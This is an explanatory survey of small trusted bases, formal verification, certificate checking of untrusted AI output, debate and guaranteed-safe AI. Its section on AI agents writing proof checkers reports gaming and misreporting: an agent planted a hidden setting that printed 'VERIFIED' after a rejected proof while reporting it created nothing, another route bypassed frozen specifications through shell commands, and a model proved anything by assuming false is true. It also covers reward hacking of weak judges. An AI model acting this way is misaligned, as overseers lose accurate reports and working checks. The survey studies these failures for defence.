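*Qmail retrospective* (2025), a programmer's reply to Bernstein, defends limits on privilege. It compares an attacker who crashes an online shop with one who steals its customers' names, addresses and credit card details. The bug needs fixing in both cases, but the shop would much prefer the crash.

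The two sides mostly measure different things, since Bernstein counts breaches and the shop owner counts losses. Suppose a component has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised by an attacker, who could then do $1 million of damage. The expected loss is $10,000. If limits on the component's privileges reduce the possible damage to $50,000, the expected loss falls to $500, which the shop owner sees as a lot of progress. Bernstein sees none, because the chance of a breach is still 1 per cent.

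They also differ over what counts as a breach. Once confined, the Netscape helper no longer had to be trusted to keep files on the disk private, but it still had to be trusted for the browser to reach the right website. Bernstein puts all the user's requirements on a single list and counts a component as trusted if it can violate any of them. If each property has its own trusted base, least privilege is a way of shrinking several of those bases. His JPEG sandbox applies least privilege until no harmful privilege remains.

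Limiting privilege and keeping the trusted base small depend on each other. If a kernel of 26 million lines enforces the limits on privilege, those limits are only as reliable as the kernel. Bernstein is right to warn that limiting a component's privileges doesn't fix the component. A designer who confines a component should be able to name the property that no longer depends on it.

### Proving a kernel correct

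A microkernel is a kernel with only the few functions that need full privilege, such as keeping programs' memory separate and passing messages between them. File systems, network software and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a microkernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, along with a mathematical proof that the C code meets its specification.

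The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification of what each operation should do, a detailed design that fixes the data structures, and the C code itself. The researchers proved that the design behaves only as the abstract specification allows, and that the C code behaves only as the design allows, so the C code obeys the abstract specification. A program called a proof assistant checked every step. Given the proof's assumptions, the kernel can never crash, loop forever or be compromised by a malicious request from another program.

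According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the first proof of the kernel covered 7,500 lines of its C code and left out the code that starts the machine. The proof took 200,000 lines of script and about 20 person-years. Of those, 11 went into the kernel's own proof and most of the rest into tools that others could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken only 2.2 person-years.

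The work confirmed Saltzer and Schroeder's worry that errors can stay hidden in normal use. Before the proof of the C code began in earnest, student projects and an adaptation to another processor had found 16 defects. The proof found another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the design, but a good number could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

Heiser (2026), in *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics*, explains why a proof like seL4's was feasible only for a small system. Verification effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as long takes about four times the work. Dividing a system into k separate modules could ideally cut the effort to 1/k, but the functions of a microkernel depend on each other too closely for that. If Linux's specification were about 3,000 times as large as seL4's, in proportion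 to its code, proving Linux correct in the same way would take something like a hundred million person-years. Modules, better tools and AI would lower that figure, but a smaller specification would still take less work to verify.

A system that has been proved correct is also hard to change. When Klein and colleagues added a faster way for programs to reply to messages, they changed less than 5 per cent of the code, but the change broke assumptions throughout the proof. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, 17 per cent of the original effort.

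The original proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. Heiser reports that the team has since removed the compiler from the trusted base by proving that the machine code matches the C code. The kernel is still exposed to faulty hardware and to programs that leak secrets through the timing of their actions. As of March 2026, the proof covered only processors running a single core.

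The trusted base can also be larger than the kernel. The designers of seL4 made its kernel easier to verify by moving decisions about allocating memory out of it. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the program now making those decisions is still part of the trusted base. People can verify that program separately, but counting only the kernel's 8,700 lines understates how much code the system relies on.

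### Attacks on aircraft

A proof cannot show that its own assumptions match the world, so it is useful to have attackers test the finished system. DARPA, the US military's research agency, did this in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), written by the programme's managers, describes how a "red team" of professional attackers first spent six weeks on each unmodified vehicle, with full access to documents and source code. The team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They cut off the legitimate operator of a small quadcopter in flight and took over the controls.

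Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, mostly in languages that rule out common memory errors, and proved that it would ignore any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The red team got another six weeks and failed to break in.

In the next test, which bears more directly on the value of a small base, the researchers used seL4 to divide the quadcopter's mission computer into two compartments. One held the security-critical code, and the other held Linux and an unverified camera program. They gave the red team full administrator rights inside the Linux compartment, as if an attack had already succeeded there. The red team destroyed the camera program while the quadcopter was flying but could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight.

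*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how Boeing engineers rebuilt an existing helicopter, the Unmanned Little Bird, along similar lines. They first ran the old software unchanged in a virtual machine on seL4. This step added no security by itself. They then split the software into compartments connected by narrow channels and rewrote the most critical compartments, but left the camera software in Linux. In 2013, the red team could crash the original helicopter or send it anywhere. In February 2017, with a safety pilot on board, the rebuilt helicopter flew normally while under attack from rogue camera software and a virus on a maintenance worker's USB stick.

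These results are impressive, but they do not show how much the proofs contributed. The original quadcopter had no security, so checking credentials alone would have stopped some of the early attacks. No team tested a comparison vehicle with the same compartments but an unverified kernel. The tests also excluded physical tampering and radio jamming. Cofer (2018), writing about the team that rebuilt the aircraft, calls the red team "friendly adversaries" who reported problems between rounds so that the developers could fix them. That is a sensible way to build a secure system, but it makes the final test less independent. DARPA later invited anyone at the DEF CON hacking convention to try to take over the drone. Air Force Magazine, citing the programme manager, reports that nobody succeeded.

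### Would a small kernel have stopped real flaws?

Biggs and colleagues took all 115 Linux kernel flaws classed as critical up to late 2017 and asked what each would have done in a hypothetical system with the same features built on seL4. They judged each flaw by its effect on a hypothetical bug-free application that needed a network connection, file storage and a display. Two of the three researchers classified every flaw separately, and the third settled disagreements. They could not classify three of the flaws because they had too little information.

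| Effect of the small kernel | Flaws | Share of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw cannot harm the application | 33 | 29% |
| The flaw cannot occur if the kernel has a correctness proof | 12 | 11% |
| The application can lose a service, but not data | 19 | 17% |
| An attacker can still read or alter some of the application's data | 43 | 38% |
| No improvement | 5 | 4% |

One of the 33 flaws was in a driver for wireless devices. A miscalculated length let an attacker overwrite memory, and because Linux runs the driver inside the kernel, the attacker could then take control of the whole machine. On a microkernel, the driver would be a separate program with little access to anything but the Wi-Fi connection. In one of the five hopeless cases, a touchscreen driver had access to the chip that holds the phone's start-up software, so an attacker could replace that software and control the phone before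 the kernel began to run.

Biggs and colleagues emphasise that 96 per cent of the flaws would no longer be critical, but the 40 per cent that would disappear altogether seems the better measure of what a small kernel that has been proved correct does for the application. In the largest group of flaws, the attacker can still reach data because the flaw is in something the application uses, such as the file system. Moving the file system out of the kernel does not remove it from the application's trusted base unless the application also encrypts its files and checks them for changes.

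The estimates are probably somewhat generous. Heiser is one of seL4's creators, and the imaginary application makes the best possible use of the kernel's protections. The study also counts the Linux flaws the new design would remove but not the flaws it might introduce, for example in the messages between its many separate programs. Heiser notes in his later article that commercial systems built on microkernels have had critical flaws too. On the other hand, the researchers counted a compromised display as a danger even though many applications don't need a display.

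### Where errors remain after a proof

Compilers provide the clearest comparison between proved and unproved software. The computer scientist John Regehr and his colleagues built Csmith, which tests C compilers on randomly generated programs. Fisher and colleagues report that it had found 325 bugs by 2011. One of the compilers it tested was CompCert. Its developer, Xavier Leroy, had proved that CompCert's translations preserve the meaning of the source program. CompCert's code and proof together came to 42,000 lines and took three person-years.

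Csmith did find bugs in CompCert. Some were in the part that reads the source program, which the proof did not then cover, and others were in the hardware description that the proof assumed was correct. But in the middle stages, where every other compiler had mistranslated programs, Regehr's team found no such errors after about six years of processor time. This is better evidence about proof than the aircraft tests are, because Csmith tested all the compilers in the same way. Leroy has since rewritten and verified the part that reads the source.

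Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern on a larger scale in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs that keep copies of data on several computers. In more than eight months of reading code and testing, they found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that keep the copies consistent. The mature unverified systems they looked at for comparison had many bugs in those protocols.

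Eleven of the bugs arose in the "shim layer", which connects the proved code to the network and the disk. Verdi's developers assumed that one read from the network would always return a complete request, so the server crashed when only part of a request arrived. Verdi also used line breaks to separate commands without checking for line breaks inside them, so a client could insert extra commands. When Verdi saved its data, it erased the old copy before the new one was safely on disk.

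Three more bugs were in the verification tools, and two of those could make a tool approve an incorrect program. The last two were in specifications. IronFleet's servers carried out a repeated request only once, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never meant to guarantee this behavior. No proof could settle this disagreement over what the specification should have required.

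The faulty parts typically came to a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of everything the systems trusted. This weakens the simple version of the argument for small size, because so little code accounted for all the known bugs. But the bugs were in the trusted parts that nobody had proved correct, as we would expect from the argument. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and no bugs in its shim layer. Fonseca and colleagues deliberately left the operating system and the hardware out of their search, so the study cannot show that those were sound.

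Adding up the chances of failure helps explain the pattern. If each of the ten parts has a 1 per cent chance of failure, and a proof reduces that to 0.01 per cent for nine of them, the bound falls from 10 per cent to 1.09 per cent. Nearly all of what remains comes from the unproved part, so proving the other nine more thoroughly would barely lower the bound. Fonseca and colleagues instead built a testing kit for the interfaces, which detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

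When the study appeared, the engineer Derek Jones raised a fair objection in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), a message to a mailing list on system safety. He argued that proof should be compared with other methods given the same resources. A team that spent 11 person-years testing a 9,000-line kernel might also produce something very reliable. Klein and colleagues estimated that they could build and prove a second kernel in eight person-years, about twice the predicted effort for a kernel with no special assurance. That makes proof look practical for a part that thousands of systems will share, but it doesn't answer Jones's objection, because it doesn't compare the errors each method leaves after the same effort.

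Even a perfect trusted base protects only the properties that don't depend on what the untrusted parts produce. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* says that its method works when the system's structure is enough to enforce the property. The quadcopter kept flying without its camera program because flying did not require the camera. If its job had been to find a lost hiker, the camera program would have had to be trusted for that job, and the kernel could only have stopped its failure from spreading. Much of what people want from an AI model likewise depends on what the untrusted model produces.

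## Checking the work of an untrusted AI

Confining an AI model does not make its answers right, but some answers are easy to check without trusting the model. Suppose a model reports that 8,633 is 89 × 97. Finding the two factors takes some searching, but anyone can multiply them to confirm the result. The factors are a certificate, meaning evidence that comes with an answer and makes the answer easier to confirm than to find. If every answer must come with a certificate, the model can stay untrusted, as long as the checker that accepts or rejects the certificates is trustworthy.

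### Soundness

The checker's most important property is soundness. Call whoever produces the answer the prover. A checker is sound with error ε if, for every possible prover and every false claim,

Pr[the checker accepts the claim] ≤ ε

The probability comes from the checker's own random choices, not from assumptions about typical provers. "Every possible prover" includes one that has unlimited computing power, has read the checker's source code and gives whatever answers are most likely to fool it. A benchmark score is much weaker evidence, because a model that gets 99 per cent of test questions right may still be wrong about the one question its user cares about.

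A checker that rejects everything is sound but useless, so a good checker must also be complete, meaning that for every true claim, some prover can get the checker to accept it. If completeness fails, users lose good answers but don't rely on false ones as a result.

In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a check on matrix multiplication that uses randomness to save work. Suppose an untrusted model has to multiply A = [[1,2],[3,4]] by B = [[5,6],[7,8]], and reports the product C = [[19,22],[43,51]]. The last entry should be 50. Instead of redoing the multiplication, the checker picks a random vector r whose entries are all 0 or 1, and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is correct, the two always agree. Here they agree for two of the four possible vectors:

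| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Error exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | No |
| (1,0) | (5,7) | (19,43) | (19,43) | No |
| (0,1) | (6,8) | (22,50) | (22,51) | Yes |
| (1,1) | (11,15) | (41,93) | (41,94) | Yes |

If C is not the product AB, at least half of the vectors r with entries 0 or 1 reveal the error, however large the matrices. Let D = AB − C. Since C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d, in row i and column j. The vectors can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in their jth entry. Changing that entry from 0 to 1 changes the ith entry of Dr by d, so Dr is nonzero for at least one vector in each pair, and that vector reveals the error.

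One check therefore has a soundness error of at most 1/2. If one check has error ε, then k independent checks have error at most εᵏ, because a false claim has to pass them all. Twenty of Freivalds' checks have at most a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of accepting a wrong product. For matrices with a thousand rows and columns, computing the product the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while twenty checks take about 60 million.

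The random vectors must stay hidden from the model until it has submitted its answer. If the model could predict that the checker would use (1,0), it could put any number of errors in the second column without being caught. The source of randomness is therefore part of the trusted base. The bound also applies to each attempt separately. A model that submits a million false products, each facing twenty checks, could expect to get about one through. With forty checks each, the chance that any gets through is again below one in a million.

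### Interactive proofs

Some claims have no known short certificate, but a prover can still establish them by answering questions. The standard example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some pairs. Two graphs have the same structure if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that they have the same structure by supplying the relabelling, but nobody knows a short certificate that works in general for proving that they differ.

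*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way around this. The checker secretly picks one of the two graphs, shuffles its labels at random and asks the prover which graph it came from. If the structures differ, a powerful enough prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled graph contains no information about its origin, so any prover is right only half the time. Twenty rounds again reduce the chance of error to below one in a million.

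Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem allows the prover unlimited computing power, so it doesn't show that a real AI could be the prover. Shu and colleagues tested ten models on 100 tasks, 40 with several rounds of questions and the rest with a single certificate. OpenAI's since superseded GPT-5.6 Sol, the better of the two models they ran three times, completed 62 tasks on average, including 21 of the 40 with several rounds. In eight of those 40 it found the right method but still failed, for example by breaking the rules of the exchange. These failures made the model less useful but not more dangerous, because each checker had at most about a one in eight million chance of accepting a false claim.

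Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, propose training a model to prove to a checker that its answers are correct. The checker has soundness error s, meaning that no prover can convince it of a wrong answer with probability greater than s. A model is β-self-proving if, on a question drawn at random from a given source, it convinces the checker of its answer with probability at least β. Such a model is right with probability at least β − s. If it convinces the checker on 95 per cent of questions, and s is 1 per cent, it is right on at least 94 per cent.

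The user also learns something about each answer, not only about the average. The 95 per cent figure applies only to questions like those in training. On an unfamiliar question the model may well fail to prove anything, but the checker is just as sound, so a wrong answer still has at most a 1 per cent chance of being accepted.

As a demonstration, Amit and colleagues trained a small model to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove the result. Such a proof is easy to state. For example, 6 is the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 because it divides both, and any number that divides both must also divide their difference, 18 − 12 = 6. One of their training methods has the model imitate successful proofs. The other rewards the model whenever the checker accepts its proof, so the training is only as good as the checker. They regard the now common practice of training models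 on automatically checkable rewards as a version of this second method.

A checker can also screen an AI's actions. In *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let language models draft plans for charging and discharging a battery. Without screening, one model broke the battery's limits in 98 per cent of runs. When a trusted program tested every step first and a trusted planner replaced the bad ones, no violations took effect. The system also rejected every step proposed by an attacker that knew exactly how the screening worked, and ran at the planner's ordinary speed. With a more helpful model on a problem of scheduling power stations, the system ran almost three times as fast, at 2.1 per cent extra cost. This method needs exact limits to test and a safe alternative for every situation, and few of the jobs people give AI agents have both.

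### Machine-checked mathematics

A mathematical proof is a certificate too, but a human reader can miss a gap in it. Nor can any mathematician personally verify every result, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". Leonardo de Moura introduced the proof assistant Lean in 2013, and mathematicians have since used it to build a large library of checked results.

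Lean treats each statement as a kind of object, and a proof of the statement as an object of that kind. For example, to prove "if P and Q, then Q and P", the user supplies a rule that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that the first thing returned is a proof of Q and the second a proof of P. A long proof consists of many such steps, each applying an axiom, a definition or an earlier theorem.

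People rarely write out every step of a proof. They use tactics, which are programs that search for the steps, and increasingly they use language models. In *Lean*, notes from a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Subramanian (2026) describes the result as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. If a faulty tactic or a dishonest model produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. In a talk also titled *Lean*, de Moura (2026) adds that users can export a proof and check it with a separate program, so they need not rely on one kernel. They still have to read the statement themselves, because the kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

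The year 2026 put this arrangement to heavy use. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Live Science (September 2026), in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. It shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer has checked the proof. Interviewing 10,000 agents about their reasoning would have been hopeless, but nobody had to, because the checker needed only the finished proof. (The check could not settle who deserves the credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.)

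On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, which leaves roughly 400 without it.

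Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, 0.4 per cent, but it counts only the errors that somebody noticed within a day. If a manuscript has a formally checked proof, a reader has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim, which may take a page or two of reading. Without one, an expert has to go through the whole argument and can easily miss a sign error that a proof-checking kernel would catch. The release shows that AI can now produce mathematics faster than people can referee it, though this matters much less where the proof code exists.

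### Letting AI agents write the checkers

When an untrusted model writes the checker, someone has to verify the checker by other means. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) tried to provide such means. AI agents wrote all of the project's proofs and code, and no human reviewed any of it.

The checkers are for solvers, programs that decide whether a set of constraints has a solution. Engineers use solvers for many tasks, including searching for attacks on a security protocol. Anyone can test a solution that a solver finds, but there is nothing to test when it answers "unsatisfiable", meaning that no solution exists and therefore no attack. Solvers are large programs with a history of errors, and a wrong "unsatisfiable" can lead engineers to believe that a vulnerable protocol is safe.

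A solver can, however, write out a certificate for this answer. Take four constraints on two yes-or-no variables:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate has two steps. The first adds the constraint "x" and cites constraints 1 and 2. If x were false, constraint 1 would force y to be true, and constraint 2 would then fail. The second step cites the new constraint along with 3 and 4. Since x is true, constraint 3 forces y to be true, and constraint 4 then fails. The four constraints therefore contradict one another. Because each step lists the constraints it needs, the checker never has to search, which keeps it small enough for a machine-checked proof that it is sound.

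For each checker, Philipp's agents first wrote a specification, a slow version and a proof that the slow version is sound, using Isabelle, a proof assistant with a small kernel like Lean's. They then wrote a fast version in the programming language Rust and verified it with a tool called Verus. This verification looks circular because Verus relies on a solver, z3, so Philipp extracted a certificate for each of z3's answers and ran it through the new checkers, including the slow ones, which do not depend on Verus.

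All 3,726 of z3's answers about the test programs and the checkers passed, as did 15,662 of 15,693 results from clingo, a solver for a different kind of problem. The z3 result is weaker evidence about other software, because the format was built for these test programs. The comparison with existing tools is more impressive, because it found errors in three established proof checkers and five solvers. One proof checker accepted an empty certificate for constraints that have a solution. Another read −010 as −8, because a leading zero sometimes marks a number in base eight, and so found a contradiction that wasn't there.

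The remaining trusted base is substantial. It includes Isabelle's kernel, several compilers, the part of Verus that translates Rust programs into logic, the parsers that read the input, the code that prints the verdict, and the specifications. The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of proofs and verified Rust, while the human had about 5,100 lines of specification to review. But up to about 9,800 further lines, mostly parsers and the tools used to police the agents, are trusted although nobody proved them correct and no human read them. Philipp relied on second versions and on tests with planted errors to check this code. In the parser for one type of query, the agents' original tests failed to detect 15 of 18 planted errors, and three of those 15 could have led the checker to accept a false claim.

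Philipp then attacked the system. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the tools around them failed in six places. The protection on frozen specifications blocked changes through the file editor but not through ordinary shell commands. In another attack, a hidden setting made the program print "VERIFIED" after the checker had rejected the proof. The agent that planted this change had reported creating nothing. Philipp closed these gaps, but the protective tools still run under the same user account as the agents, so a determined agent might be able to switch them off. The errors were in the unproved code around a proved core, as in the verified distributed systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined.

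Rewarding an AI for passing a check gives it a reason to look for gaps in the check. Philipp describes an earlier project whose model learned to insert the assumption that false is true, which let it prove anything. The best solution is probably a checker the model can't exploit, which now looks achievable with reasonable resources for narrow mathematical claims.

### Debate, with a person as the checker

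Most questions people ask about an AI's work can't be put as formal statements to prove. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate to extend the idea of interactive proofs to human judgement. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a person, or a weaker AI standing in for one, picks the winner. Each debater can direct the judge to the weakest point in the other's case, so the judge needs to examine only a small part of a large argument.

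*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this could work. Alice claims that most of the 99 published papers on a question support her conclusion, and she names 66 that she says do. If her claim is false, at most 49 papers support her, so at least 17 of the 66 don't. Her opponent Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of finding one that doesn't support her. If he makes 20 random picks, the chance that he finds none is less than 1 per cent.

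If Alice instead says that exactly 50 papers support her, a single false claim would make her conclusion wrong, and Bob may have to examine all 50. Li and colleagues let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. They measure this sensitivity with a number ρ, which is 4 in the first example. If every claim splits into further claims, down to depth d, Bob catches a liar with probability at least 1/ρᵈ in each run. With ρ = 4 and d = 3 that is 1 in 64, so about 300 runs would catch Alice 99 per cent of the time if she lies. To examine every claim at the bottom level, Bob would have to look at 99³, or nearly a million.

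The rule about sensitivity answers an objection to debate that dates from 2020. A dishonest debater can sometimes build a long argument with a flaw that neither side can find, which leaves an honest opponent unable to show what is wrong with it. A protocol from 2025 avoided such arguments for claims that are not too sensitive, but it guaranteed honesty only on average over many questions. Li and colleagues prove that under their rules honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. They also prove that no protocol can do better on such problems if it treats the judge as a black box that answers questions.

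That black box is the weak point, because the theorems assume the judge answers each small question correctly. Real judges make mistakes, and a debater can learn which ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that earlier guarantees for conversations between people and language models also assumed an idealised checker. Asking the judge again doesn't fix this, because a judge who falls for an argument once will probably fall for it again. Freivalds' check, by contrast, draws a fresh random vector each time, so its errors are independent.

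Even a judge who reaches the right verdict can be misled about other matters. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can influence what the judge believes about those matters by choosing which true evidence to present and how to frame it.

Experiments are therefore needed to find out how well debate works in practice. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised accuracy by 6.9 per cent, while advice from a single AI lowered it by 1.3 per cent. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific topics that few people know much about, and arranged for about half their judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. The judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to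 57.6 per cent. A single AI adviser produced no improvement.

This is a real gain, but judges who had read a debate were still wrong 42 per cent of the time, which is too often for a checker to count as sound. Guessing would be wrong 50 per cent of the time. Results with weaker AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's appeared to fall from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent.

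Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They had one model solve programming and logic puzzles, a critic agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judge it. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because an objection such as "your program fails on this input" is a small certificate that helps only a judge who runs the program. In contrast, *Trust but Verify* (2026) found that an AI checker's verdicts fell to nearly chance on a set of very hard questions because it knew too little about the subject.

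Developers would mainly use debate in training, where the model has many opportunities to find the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as the judge, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with a critic, compared with 72.6 without one, and then stayed near its peak. Training with the true answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed almost half the gap in peak accuracy.

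However, the critic had to keep its objections short. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, the critic wrote longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. They think the players will probably exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. So debate can make a judge harder to fool, but each success so far has depended on someone noticing how the judge was being fooled.

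### Research that nobody can certify

Many AI developers hope to hand over alignment research to AI systems, and some of that work is easy to check. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues asked AI agents at Anthropic to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. Each failure came with a way to measure it. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

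Models do much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked them to choose one from each pair. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for humans. Random guessing would match that model's score about one time in 25. Sarah Wang (November 2026) repeated the test with three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, and two scored near chance and one below it. With only 92 pairs, differences of a few points mean little, but there is no sign that models are improving at this as they improve at mathematics.

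Chen's agents had something close to a checker, because the researchers could rerun the measurement on any method the agents proposed. The check was not sound, since a method might lower the measured rate of deception by making the deception harder to detect, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Still, the researchers can devise a new measurement that the agents haven't seen. But for a proposal for aligning systems that don't exist yet, there is nothing to measure, and TASTE can only compare a model's opinion with the opinions of experts, who may be wrong.

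A laboratory can delegate work with checkable results, such as proofs, to an AI without trusting it. But if the laboratory lets an AI decide which line of research to pursue, or whether the evidence for a safety method is good enough to release a model, the AI becomes a trusted component. The current evidence that it would be trustworthy in that role is poor.

Human reviewers are not sound checkers either, but their review works well enough in science, where researchers write few proposals and most are not trying to get bad ones accepted. AI systems doing research can write thousands. If a reviewer approves one bad proposal in five and makes each decision independently, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of ten bad proposals will be approved. Even a model with no bad intentions could get bad proposals through in this way if its training rewarded it for getting proposals approved.

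One way to get more from untrusted AI researchers is to have them attack safety methods instead of recommending them. If an AI says a method fails, it can provide an example, such as a prompt that makes the supposedly safe model misbehave, and anyone can run it. But a claim that the method has no such failure is like a solver's answer of "unsatisfiable" without a certificate. The AI may have searched thoroughly and found nothing, or it may have found a failure and not reported it.

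## Specifications and models of the world: what a checker takes for granted

The user of a proof checker still has to read the formal statement being proved, and can easily miss a mistake in it. Suppose a company asks an AI for a program that sorts lists of numbers, and specifies that every number in the output must be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the checker would rightly accept a proof that it does. The company forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. The omission is easy to fix once somebody notices it, but checking the proof doesn't reveal it.

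A specification for a sorting program only has to describe its input and output, but one that requires an AI system never to injure anyone or black out a city has to refer to what the system's actions cause. Proving that the system meets such a specification also requires a world model, a mathematical description of the environment that predicts those effects. Whoever relies on the proof has to trust both the specification and the model.

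### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave this approach a general form. They think that tests alone cannot justify relying on a dangerous system. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, for example, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. The alternative they propose has three components:

- The **world model** predicts what the AI's actions will cause.
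- The **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** produces evidence that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

Formally, a policy π chooses actions based on what the AI has observed so far. A world model m takes the current state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification ψ gives each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, such as the highest chance of a blackout that m allows under π. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range, such as below one in a million.

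The model returns a set of distributions because some uncertainty has no known probability. An engineer may know how often a generator breaks down but not how customers will react to a price rise. The set can then include every reaction the engineer considers possible, and the verifier has to show that the policy is safe under all of them.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

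| Component | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data; 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 2: machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones; 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law; 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
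| Specification (0–7) | 0: none; 1: human judges' intuitions; 2: ordinary language that an AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 4: logic with neural networks standing for some human concepts; 5: AI-written parts that people audit | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive properties; 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee; 1–3: tests of increasing rigour | 4–5: automated searches for failures; 6–7: searches that would cover every case if they ran forever | 8: a known limit on what the search has missed so far; 9: a sound bound on the chance of failure; 10: the same, with a proof people can read |

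In their view, strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. But a designer could combine a level 9 verifier with a level 1 world model and get a flawless proof about a simulator that nobody understands. Level 5 for world models suits properties that don't depend on the world, such as correct sorting, but most of the properties people worry about do depend on it.

### Why the unproved part dominates

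A short calculation shows how much the world model matters. Let P be the probabilities in the model and Q the real ones. Suppose the verifier proves that P(harm) ≤ ε, and that P and Q differ by at most δ on every event. Harm is one of those events, so

Q(harm) ≤ P(harm) + δ ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a million and δ is 1 per cent, the real risk is at most 1.0001 per cent. A proof a thousand times stronger would lower this bound to 1.0000001 per cent, whereas halving δ would lower it to 0.5001 per cent. The real risk may be far below the bound, but a developer who advertised a risk of one in a million would be quoting the wrong number. AI has made proofs much easier to produce, which helps reduce ε, but δ still has to be estimated from measurements and expert judgement.

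Errors in the model also accumulate over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model whose chance of being wrong is at most η at each step. A policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − η)ⁿ. If η is 0.1 per cent, this lower bound is 99 per cent for ten steps but 37 per cent for a thousand. They suggest verifying a system for a limited period, after which it must be verified again or move to a safe mode. This makes each proof easier, but a hundred periods of ten steps carry the same total risk as one period of a thousand, unless somebody corrects the model between periods.

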